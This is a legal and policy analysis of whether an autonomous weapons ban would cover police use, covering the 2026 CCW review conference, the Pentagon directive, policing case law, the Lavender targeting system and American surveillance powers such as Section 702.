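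The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, bars parties from using lasers designed to blind people permanently or transferring them to anyone, but not from making or keeping them. The ban on use has the same scope as the convention, so it applies in armed conflict. The ban on transfer has no exception for police customers, so a foreign police force could not lawfully buy such a laser from a party. A government could still build one for its own police. When Australia joined, it declared that it understood the protocol to apply in all circumstances.

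| Treaty or proposal | When the ban on use applies | Other acts it forbids | Position of the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on expanding bullets (1899) | Wars between parties | None | Free to use them |
| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Armed conflict | Transfer | Outside the ban on use, but cannot buy from a party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any circumstances | Development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer | May use tear gas, because of the definition |
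| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Any circumstances | Development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer | May not use mines |
| Human Rights Watch's proposal | Any circumstances | Development, production | Bound like the army |

Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and those that target people. It would regulate other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate and requiring operators to understand how they work. The treaty would also impose a general duty to keep meaningful human control over "the use of force", a phrase the organisation chose because it covers police officers as well as soldiers. Because the duty applies to conduct rather than to a type of machine, it should also cover devices that haven't been invented yet.

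The ban on development and production matters because, without it, a treaty that bound the police would still allow a company to build the weapon for export to countries that had not joined.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's 128 parties hold a review conference every five years. Before the latest one, a group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable: 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

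The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold. But by Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text not agreed in UN drafts. On Friday a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled many delegates. The majority then gave up the word "protocol" in stages, hoping to bring in Russia and the United States.

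Under the text as it stood at about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The expert group now has a mandate to draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reported that the parties will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

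Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a binding treaty, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of armed conflict already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side.

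Counts of the treaty's supporters vary. Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. Human Rights Watch had counted at least 129 countries in favour in 2025, worldwide rather than only at the conference. On any of these counts, most governments that have taken a position want binding rules. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block them.

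None of this settled whether the instrument will cover policing. The Friday draft would have had the protocol "specify" and "codify" the law of armed conflict, and develop further rules "where appropriate". That is the only body of law named in the wording that Løvold quotes. The final mandate dropped even that reference and has no clear content. The eleven guiding principles that the parties adopted in 2019 also refer to the law of armed conflict, affirming that it applies fully to these weapons. They describe the CCW as balancing humanitarian concerns against military necessity, which does not arise in policing.

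This is decent evidence for Human Rights Watch's forecast, since delegates who spend a decade on the law of war will probably write rules for war. But those rules could leave out the police without any government proposing it, and the record does not show that any government was trying to exclude them.

### Whom the American directive binds

The main US document on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover the police. Deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and the Defense Department revised it in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) lists the offices, commands and agencies to which it applies, ending with all other entities "within the DoD". City police, immigration officers and federal prison guards fall outside it because they belong to other departments or governments.

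Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA either, although the agency has used armed drones. The organisation found that, a decade after the directive's first version, the United States still had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement, border control or other settings outside armed conflict. It wanted a national law or policy that would apply to every agency.

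Within the department, the directive is in some ways broader than the Geneva talks. The annotated text published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, shows that it covers non-lethal as well as lethal force. But it excludes unarmed vehicles, so an unarmed drone that follows a man by recognizing his face needs no approval under the directive.

That exemption matters because a user can arm a drone later. Critics complained that early American armed drones had escaped proper review because the military first flew them unarmed, for surveillance. The 2023 version of the directive responds to this, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges, by requiring a new review if an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment change substantially. Moving a weapon from a battlefield to an American street would be such a change. But if a police department bought the same system from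 the manufacturer, the directive would not require anyone to repeat the review.

The directive would be an imperfect model for police in any case. Senior officials can waive its reviews "in cases of urgent military need", and it permits foreign sales that go through the usual approvals. A Pentagon spokesman reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The directive also does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it requires. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive.

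These rules may be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about speeding up the adoption of AI in defence and intelligence. It gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, or what a new version would change, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the directive's scope. The memorandum also went to the secretary of homeland security and the director of the FBI, but its instruction on autonomous weapons is for the defence secretary alone, so an update that merely followed that instruction would not extend the directive to the police.

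Some of the safeguards may already be weaker than the 2023 text suggests. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a January Defense Department memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee put that requirement into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If passed, the provision would stop the department from dropping the requirement without Congress, but it too is addressed to the department.

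Critics of the update have also concentrated on war. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent the defence secretary six questions about it. Gallego (2026) asked about friendly fire, harm to civilians in countries that host American forces, and enemies who might trick a weapon into attacking the wrong target. He did not ask about domestic use of the technology. A senator questioning the Pentagon will naturally ask about soldiers, but nobody in the Pentagon's chain of command is responsible for the police.

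### How strong is the forecast?

Defenders of the CCW can reply that a new protocol need not have the same scope as the convention. The 2001 amendment expressly allows later protocols to apply, exclude or modify that scope, so the drafters could add a sentence extending the ban to law enforcement.

This is legally correct, but past practice is discouraging. States have adopted one protocol since the amendment, on unexploded munitions left behind by war, and they limited it to armed conflict. When they rewrote the protocol on landmines in 1996, they extended it to civil wars but excluded riots in the same article. Because states decide by consensus, a government that dislikes foreign scrutiny of its police could block the extra sentence even if it accepted everything else.

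Other UN bodies could address police use of AI. The Human Rights Council need not limit itself to war, and the General Assembly decides by vote. Løvold reported that 163 countries voted for an Assembly resolution on AI weapons on 29 October 2026, three weeks before the Geneva conference. The Assembly cannot impose a treaty on states, but it can adopt one for them to join. It did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the text.

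The Mine Ban Treaty is another precedent. Canada and other governments, disappointed by the 1996 protocol on landmines, negotiated the treaty outside the UN and finished it the next year. China, Russia and the United States never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the same way could cover police from the start, but those three countries would probably stay out, so it would not restrain their police.

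Human rights bodies do not always address policing either. In 2022, the Human Rights Council passed a resolution on the human rights implications of new technologies, but its title limits the subject to "the military domain". The UN Human Rights Committee, a separate body, has also addressed peacetime use. In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, it advised states not to put autonomous weapons into operation "either in times of war or in times of peace" unless their use conforms with the right to life.

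A more basic objection is that neither soldiers nor police are under a ban yet, so there is no loophole. For the forecast to come true, states would have to agree on a ban and limit it to war, police forces would have to want the weapons, and national laws would have to let police buy them. The November conference made agreement on a ban less likely before 2029.

Campaigners could answer that scope is easier to change in a draft than in a finished treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention still has its 1993 exception for law enforcement, and states did not narrow it until 2021, when they did so for one class of chemicals. If the expert group begins in 2027 with a text on the conduct of hostilities, states that want to add policing will have to reopen that text.

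There is also a case for accepting a ban that covers only war. Many governments guard their control over policing more closely than their freedom to choose weapons, and some that now support the treaty might withdraw their support if it had to cover both. A narrow ban could still save lives in wars, where these weapons are most likely to appear in large numbers. But a government might cite the omission as evidence that the world accepts such weapons in police hands, much as American officials once cited police tear gas to defend using gas in Vietnam. That argument would be wrong, because a ban limited to war would not authorise police use, and existing rules on policing would still apply.

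## The view that policing law is already stricter than the law of war

One reply to the campaigners is that the existing rules on policing give enough protection. On this view, police are hardly ever allowed to shoot to kill, so they could hardly ever let a machine do it, and there is no loophole for a treaty to close.

Most of the legal argument for this view comes from *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a briefing for the Geneva Academy, a research centre on the law of war and human rights. Brehm wanted delegates to treaty talks to discuss human rights law because it restricts autonomous weapons so tightly, and she did not conclude that the talks could ignore the police.

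### Categories and individuals

Machines are fairly well suited to targeting by category. A designer can describe an enemy tank by its shape and heat, and a commander who sends the weapon to a small area for a short time can arguably presume that whatever matches the description is a lawful target. Brehm finds this presumption much weaker for people, who may surrender or collapse from their wounds. But the law of war at least allows a commander to start with a category of target.

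Courts have already applied human rights law to automated killing. East Germany lined its western border with mines and automatic guns and ordered its guards to "annihilate" anyone who tried to cross. After reunification, German courts convicted some of those responsible, who complained to the European Court of Human Rights and lost. The court objected to the "automatic and indiscriminate effect" of the weapons and to the categorical nature of the orders, even though the government had marked the zone clearly and tried to keep people out of it.

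In a Turkish case, security forces had laid mines around their station, behind a fence with warning signs. A boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep into the minefield and lost a leg. The court accepted that the mines were there to protect the station but still found a violation, because the forces had mined the village's grazing land and had not done enough to keep people out.

Unlike a mine, a camera with good software might be able to tell a shepherd from an attacker. Brehm argues that better recognition solves only part of the problem, because the right to life belongs to suspects as well as to innocent people. In cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, the court held that soldiers still had to assess whether lethal force was absolutely necessary when a man ignored a warning, seemed to have a weapon or wore the other side's uniform. A designer would program a sentry gun to detect features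 like these.

She adds that police usually justify a shooting by the danger to the officer or to someone nearby. If a machine replaces the officer, much of that danger disappears, and with it much of the justification for killing.

Brehm concludes that, outside combat, a human must be personally engaged in every use of force. She applies the same rule to policing during a war, so an army could not ring a prisoner-of-war camp with guns that fire at anyone who tries to escape. She leaves open one possible exception, taken from Christof Heyns, for a constantly supervised system that targets only a specific hostage-taker and fires in the split second he is exposed.

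Arming the machine with pepper spray would not avoid the problem, because stopping or holding someone also needs a justification specific to that person. In a case from Azerbaijan, border officers held an airline passenger because of a database error, and the court found no unlawful detention, partly because a human official promptly corrected the error.

Akkuş (2022), in *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States*, reaches a similar conclusion from the duties to plan operations, choose suitable weapons and train officers. Some of the argument is less convincing. The training rules assume a human officer, but a police force could test software instead of training it. Akkuş also concedes that a machine could satisfy the duty to choose a suitable weapon if it could judge when to shoot as a person would. Part of the argument therefore depends on how good the technology is, unlike Brehm's requirement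 that a human decide in each case.

### Lavender and doubt about a target

The war in Gaza produced the best-known example of software that marks people by category. In *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) reported on an Israeli system of that name, relying on accounts from six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting. It was designed to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, and it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

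The officers said that about 10% of the people marked were marked in error, including some with only a loose connection to an armed group or none. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Other software called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the marked men so that the air force could bomb them once they had gone home, often at night with their families.

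These figures count people marked, not people killed.

Attackers must presume that a doubtful target is a civilian, but Additional Protocol I does not say how much doubt is enough. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that it would apply the presumption only where "substantial doubt" remained. The US Defense Department did not clearly accept such a presumption in its manual until 2023. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, though it accepts that it must distinguish fighters from civilians.

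Brehm discusses a proposal by two military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, for algorithms that would measure doubt and have adjustable thresholds for it. She concedes that this approach suits the law of war, which tolerates some mistaken deaths if the attacker took proper precautions. On that approach, a machine is acceptable if it kills fewer of the wrong people overall than soldiers do. Police could not defend shooting an innocent man by citing a low overall error rate.

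Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty clause on weapon reviews, doubts that the legal categories can be turned into code. Whether someone has a continuous combat role or is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on context, and detecting a rifle is not enough to establish either.

A 10% error rate does not by itself make an attack unlawful. The 20-second check is harder to defend, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and by the officers' account the army did not require anyone to look at the intelligence behind the mark. Checking for a male voice or name would reveal that a woman had been marked by mistake, but not that a male civilian had.

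Israel disputed the account from the start. In 2024 the army said that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarised it, the army's position was that the computer's output was only advisory and humans made the key decisions.

The argument intensified again in September 2026 with the release of *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) described their film as evidence that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. It is based on interviews with 24 Israeli intelligence officers, according to the NAZA Documentary website. The army denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths or ignoring the results of its attacks (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy,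 IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). It also argued that some of the witnesses were not fully qualified to testify about what they described (Shapiro, 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*).

Both sides agree that the army used AI in its intelligence work, but they disagree about how meaningful the human review was. The denial and the testimony are a little closer than they sound, because an officer who approves a computer's suggestion after 20 seconds has formally selected the target himself. The figures of 37,000 and 10% still rest on what the officers told Abraham.

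*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found Lavender in breach of the law of armed conflict. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues more broadly that lawyers examine attacks one at a time and so miss the total. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 a day in 2014.

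Ben Daniel is a fierce critic who regards the war as genocide, and his figures do not show how much of the effect came from AI and how much from looser rules about what the air force could bomb. But he is right that the law has no good way to review thousands of approvals that each took seconds.

### The same score in a police station

Under policing law, gang membership alone is never enough to justify shooting someone. A police list of gang members therefore could not justify a shooting, even if it were as accurate as the officers said Lavender was, or had no errors at all.

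The answer is less clear for an arrest. American police need probable cause, which the Supreme Court has never expressed as a percentage, and 90% sounds like more than enough. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the court held that a trained dog's reaction justified the search of a truck, although a dog cannot explain its reaction. Some countries also make it a crime to belong to certain organisations, so membership there is itself grounds for suspicion.

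But the dog was reacting to a smell from that truck on that day, and a defendant can challenge its training and test results. A score based on someone's contacts and movements may contain no evidence of any crime. A judge who issues a warrant must have facts to assess and cannot simply adopt someone else's conclusion. European law likewise requires reasonable grounds for suspecting the particular person. Brehm notes that police may not rely mainly on traits such as ethnicity or religion, which a profile can easily reproduce.

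The 90% figure would not hold in a city anyway. Lavender reportedly scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. If it wrongly marked 3,700, it left more than 99.8% of those who were not militants unmarked. In a city of the same size where 500 people were planning a shooting, the same rate of false alarms would mark about 3,750 harmless people and at most 500 dangerous ones, so nearly nine in ten names would be wrong. The share of wrong names would rise because there would be far fewer people to find, even though the software would be no worse than before.

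### Three deaths in Gibraltar

Even as one piece of information among several, a score could do harm if an officer treats it as a fact. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a case that did not involve computers.

In March 1988 British special forces were helping police in Gibraltar to arrest three members of the IRA, an armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. Their superiors told them that the suspects had parked a car bomb, that any of them could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. The soldiers saw what they took for movements towards a button and fired until the suspects were dead, hitting one of them sixteen times. The three had no weapons or detonator with them, and there was no bomb in the car. But they had been planning an attack, and police later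 found their explosives in Spain.

The court blamed the authorities' planning rather than the soldiers, who had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. A bomb-disposal soldier had looked over the car from outside and reported a suspect bomb, meaning little more than that he could not rule one out. The soldiers who fired understood this as a definite identification. The authorities had presented "a series of working hypotheses" as certainties to soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead, which made lethal force "almost unavoidable". The authorities had also let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have arrested them at the border.

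Much the same could happen if software matched a face at 80% confidence and sent an armed officer an alert reading "wanted for murder". Under *McCann*, the officer's honest belief would not settle the case, because a court could ask who left the confidence level out of the alert and why nobody allowed for a mistake. This may be the strongest protection that policing law offers against AI, since it lets courts examine the decisions of the people who design the operation.

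The decision was made by only ten votes to nine, though (Tan, 1995, *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life*). The duty to plan has since become well established, and the UN Human Rights Committee also expects states to plan police operations to minimise the risk to life.

### The American standard

The international rules are stricter than the US Constitution, which American courts apply. In 1974 a Memphis officer shot Edward Garner, an unarmed fifteen-year-old, as he climbed a fence to flee a burglary that had yielded ten dollars and a purse. Tennessee law let police use any force necessary to stop a fleeing suspect. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) the Supreme Court held that police may kill such a suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury.

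So far this is close to the international standard. But the court added that police may shoot, after a warning where feasible, to prevent a suspect's escape if they have probable cause to believe the suspect has committed a violent crime. The UN Committee requires a serious and imminent threat. Shooting a man who robbed a shop at gunpoint yesterday and is now running away unarmed might therefore meet the American test but fail the international one.

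*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test for police use of force. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped him, and Graham suffered a broken foot during the encounter. The court held that force must be reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene, without hindsight, given the seriousness of the crime, the threat and any resistance. It allowed for the "split-second judgments" police often make. Federal courts generally let officers choose any reasonable option, even if a less harmful one was available.

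It is hard to see how this test would apply to an autonomous weapon. There would be no officer on the scene, and the people who programmed it would have had months to think. A remote operator in no danger also has a weaker claim to *Graham*'s allowance for haste. American courts could consider these points, but they have not had to decide such a case.

*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) brought American law somewhat closer to *McCann*. A Texas officer had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls on a rental car. When the car began to move, the officer jumped onto the door sill and about two seconds later fired the first of two shots. Barnes was killed. The lower courts had considered only the moment when the officer was in danger. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and told them to look at all the circumstances, including earlier events. It did not decide whether an officer's own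 part in creating the danger counts against him.

For a police robot, the earlier events include the decision to send it and the choice of weapon. A judge following the old approach of some courts might have ignored both.

| | International standard | US Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for lethal force | Imminent threat to life or of serious injury | Reasonable belief in a serious threat |
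| Fleeing suspect | Only if he poses a serious and imminent threat | Also if police have probable cause to believe he committed a violent crime |
| Milder means | Must be insufficient | Relevant, but officers need not choose the mildest |
| Planning | The state must minimise the need for lethal force | Earlier events count; officer-created danger undecided |

States may set stricter rules. Since 2020, California has allowed deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary to defend life, and its courts must consider what the officer did before using it.

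### Suing after the event

In the United States, lawsuits by victims or their families are the main way to enforce the constitutional limit. A suit comes after the shooting, so it can compensate them and perhaps deter the next officer, but nobody has to show a judge in advance that an armed robot is safe to use.

The suit may also fail even if the officer broke the law. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, an official pays damages only if he violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. This usually means that an earlier case with similar facts had gone against the police. *Mullenix v. Luna* (2015) concerned a Texas trooper who fired six shots from a bridge at a speeding car, hoping to disable it, and killed the driver. He had no training in this tactic, and other officers had already laid spikes across the road below. The Supreme Court gave him immunity because no precedent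 clearly forbade what he did.

Police who use a new kind of weapon benefit most from this doctrine, because no earlier cases address that weapon. Judges may also grant immunity without deciding whether the officer violated the Constitution, so the next officer can argue that the law is still unsettled.

The doctrine's critics can overstate its effect. In *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), the law professor Joanna Schwartz studied lawsuits in five federal districts and found that qualified immunity led courts to dismiss only 3.9% of the cases in which defendants could have raised it. That figure does not count people who never sued because they expected to lose, and it comes mostly from familiar kinds of police misconduct, whereas armed robots would be unfamiliar.

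Cities have no such immunity, but a plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. This could make it easier to sue a city over a robot than over a gun, which an officer may draw in a panic. A city has to buy an armed robot and will probably write rules for it, and those rules count as a policy. Suing federal agents is much harder, because the Supreme Court has almost stopped allowing people to claim damages from them directly under the Constitution.

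The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) call on states to make abusive force a crime and to hold commanders responsible if they knew or should have known of unlawful force and did not try to stop it. According to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, many of the key norms are widely regarded as binding international law. They are little help to an American plaintiff, because when the United States ratified the main civil rights treaty in 1992, it declared that the treaty's guarantees would not be enforceable in its courts without further legislation. The United Nations' *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), by Heyns, called for a concerted effort to bring national laws on police use of force into line with the international standards.

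### Armed robots and drones

In July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover inside a college building. After hours of negotiation, police put about a pound of explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to him by remote control and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

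Johnson had murdered five people and threatened to kill more, so *Garner* did not bar police from killing him. Many American lawyers thought that once police may kill a man, the method matters little. The method matters more under international rules. The ICRC objects to explosive weapons in policing partly because of the injury they do to the person who poses the threat, though it accepts small charges for breaching doors. A court following *McCann* would ask whether a cornered man was still an imminent threat to officers who could stay behind cover and send a machine.

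The Dallas case shows that police can turn an unarmed robot into a weapon in an evening without asking anyone outside the department. A human made every decision, so the case is not evidence about autonomous weapons.

San Francisco tried to write rules in advance. A 2021 California law requires local police to get elected officials' approval for military-style equipment, including ground robots and drones, under a published policy that the officials review every year. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would work. The police did not plan to give robots guns, but wanted to be able to send one in with explosives. After a week of protests, the board reversed itself, banned the practice for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

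The policy the board dropped was stricter than the Constitution and fairly close to the United Nations principles, at least on when police may kill. The protesters evidently did not trust the police to follow it, or did not want robots killing people under any rule.

In 2015, North Dakota's legislature considered a bill that would have barred all weapons on police drones. After lobbying by a police association, legislators limited the ban to lethal weapons, which left room for drones with Tasers, pepper spray or rubber bullets. Headlines announced that the state had legalised armed police drones, which was a little unfair, since no state statute had previously banned even lethal weapons on them. But the weapons left out of the ban sometimes kill, and the ICRC says that the rules on firearms should apply to any weapon to the extent that it carries a risk of death.

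Illinois, Minnesota and Virginia have closed that gap by barring police from using armed drones, and the Illinois law expressly covers non-lethal weapons such as chemical irritants. But these laws apply only to aircraft, so they would not cover a robot in Chicago or Minneapolis like the one in Dallas, which drove along a corridor. California's law covers both aircraft and ground robots, but it lets local officials approve them.

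### Who enforces the stricter rules

International law does set stricter rules for policing than for war, and those rules would prohibit almost any machine that shoots someone in the street without a human making the decision. How much the rules protect people depends on who can enforce them and when.

Enforcement is strongest where legislators have banned the weapon outright, as Illinois has with armed police drones. An officer who flies one there has broken the law, whether or not the decision was reasonable. Most European countries are subject to a weaker but broader check by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which can examine how a state planned an operation and order it to pay. The court is slow, however, and depends on governments to hand over evidence. It ruled on the Gibraltar shootings seven and a half years after they happened. In that case, ministers had signed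 certificates that prevented the inquest from examining the soldiers' training closely, and a police force might try to withhold details of its software in the same way. Russia, whose police used face recognition to arrest a peaceful protester, ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so victims of later violations there cannot take a case to the court.

Much of the United States has no statute on armed ground robots. The constitutional test for police use of force is looser than the international one, and the first person harmed by a new weapon is the most likely to lose in court because of qualified immunity. Under existing law, keeping autonomous weapons out of American policing therefore depends mainly on police chiefs choosing not to buy them.

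## The view that foreign surveillance powers are the real way in

A police force has to buy an armed robot and send it out before it can hurt anyone at home. Foreign surveillance can reach people at home without any such decision, because an agency that collects a foreigner's messages also collects the replies. Critics such as the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, have long objected that American agencies gather data under foreign intelligence rules and then use it on Americans.

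Surveillance also reverses the pattern of tear gas, because its rules are looser abroad than at home. The law of armed conflict hardly restricts watching people, and the US Constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican man's homes in Mexico without a warrant.

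Foreigners have had some protection by presidential order. In 2022 President Joe Biden ordered agencies to limit electronic spying to what was necessary and proportionate for listed purposes, and he set up a review body for complaints from people in approved countries, mostly European. He issued the order largely to keep commercial data flowing from Europe, and any later president can revoke it.

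An American agency can legally read a Dutch engineer's email in some cases where it would need a court order to read an American's. The worry is that agencies will also use methods on Americans that the law allows only against foreigners.

### Collection abroad

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, is still the main authority for American spying abroad. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that the order and its procedures let the Defense Department collect information about foreign governments, organisations and people, including terrorists and drug traffickers. The department includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Agencies may also collect in bulk, taking everything that passes along a cable and sorting it later.

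An email between two people in Ohio may well pass through another country. In 2013 The Washington Post reported, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart were tapping the private links that Google and Yahoo each used between their data centres abroad. Those links also carried Americans' email. Agencies need a court order to target an American in this way, but they may keep some of what they pick up incidentally, under procedures that the attorney general approves.

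"Foreign intelligence" can also be stretched to cover domestic surveillance. During the Vietnam War the Army used it as cover for a domestic programme called CONUS Intel, which monitored and infiltrated civil rights, anti-war and women's groups. About 1,500 agents kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Congress has tightened the law since then, but agencies may still use some foreign intelligence to vet immigrants, and a government that labels domestic groups as foreign terrorists could make more Americans subject to these powers.

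### Section 702

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies identify foreign targets by phone number or email address and require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

If one of those targets exchanged emails with a cousin in Chicago, the government also has the cousin's emails. The FBI receives only part of the collected data, but its agents may search that part for the cousin's name without a warrant. They would need a warrant to get the same emails from the cousin's own account. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans.

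The FBI has misused this access. In an opinion released in 2023, the surveillance court described searches for 133 people arrested around the time of the George Floyd protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The bureau has since tightened its procedures, and Congress wrote them into law in 2024. By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office described this increase of about a third as slight.

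The drop is good evidence that internal rules can work. It also suggests that the FBI never needed most of the earlier searches.

In a decision unsealed in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI should have had a warrant to search the data for information about a local resident who had pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. She still refused to exclude the evidence, because the agents had acted in good faith. Her ruling does not bind other district courts.

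Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. The agencies may keep using the surveillance court's latest yearly approval, given in March, until it expires on 17 March 2027. Section 702 lapsed partly because Democratic support collapsed after President Donald Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

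By November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were again pushing for renewal before their own party took control of Congress. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has sought reform for years, opposed renewal without major changes. The EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to require a warrant before agents search the data for Americans.

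In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 vote. Opponents point out that the FBI often searches for victims, such as a company that foreign hackers have broken into, and cannot show probable cause against them. This is a reasonable objection, though the proposal made exceptions for consent and emergencies. The government also stresses that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure supports collecting foreigners' messages, which the warrant requirement would not restrict.

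### Buying what a warrant would get

An agency that needs a warrant to demand records can sometimes buy them instead. Phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies, which sell the data to brokers, who sell it to governments. Officials call such data "commercially available information", and it now includes browsing histories, financial transactions and social media posts.

The Defense Department acknowledges that it buys such data but has not disclosed how much. The public has learned about these purchases mostly from journalists and members of Congress. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records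 a day and sometimes includes the contents of communications.

For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a third party, such as a bank or phone company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for a week of phone location records, which Chief Justice John Roberts called "a detailed chronicle of a person's physical presence". The court did not decide how far the exception extends.

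*Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) extended *Carpenter*. After an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union, police asked Google to search its users' location histories for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. According to Just Security, the court applied *Carpenter*'s reasoning to the compelled disclosure of even a short period of location history, because a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

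The government holds that both cases concern records it compels a company to produce, so neither applies when a broker sells them willingly. In a 2021 memo to Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence. It added that its staff needed special permission to search the American part of its location data and had received that permission five times in two and a half years.

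This argument has some force. A phone company must comply with a court order, whereas a broker already sells the same file to advertisers and hedge funds. It seems odd that everyone except the government should be able to buy it.

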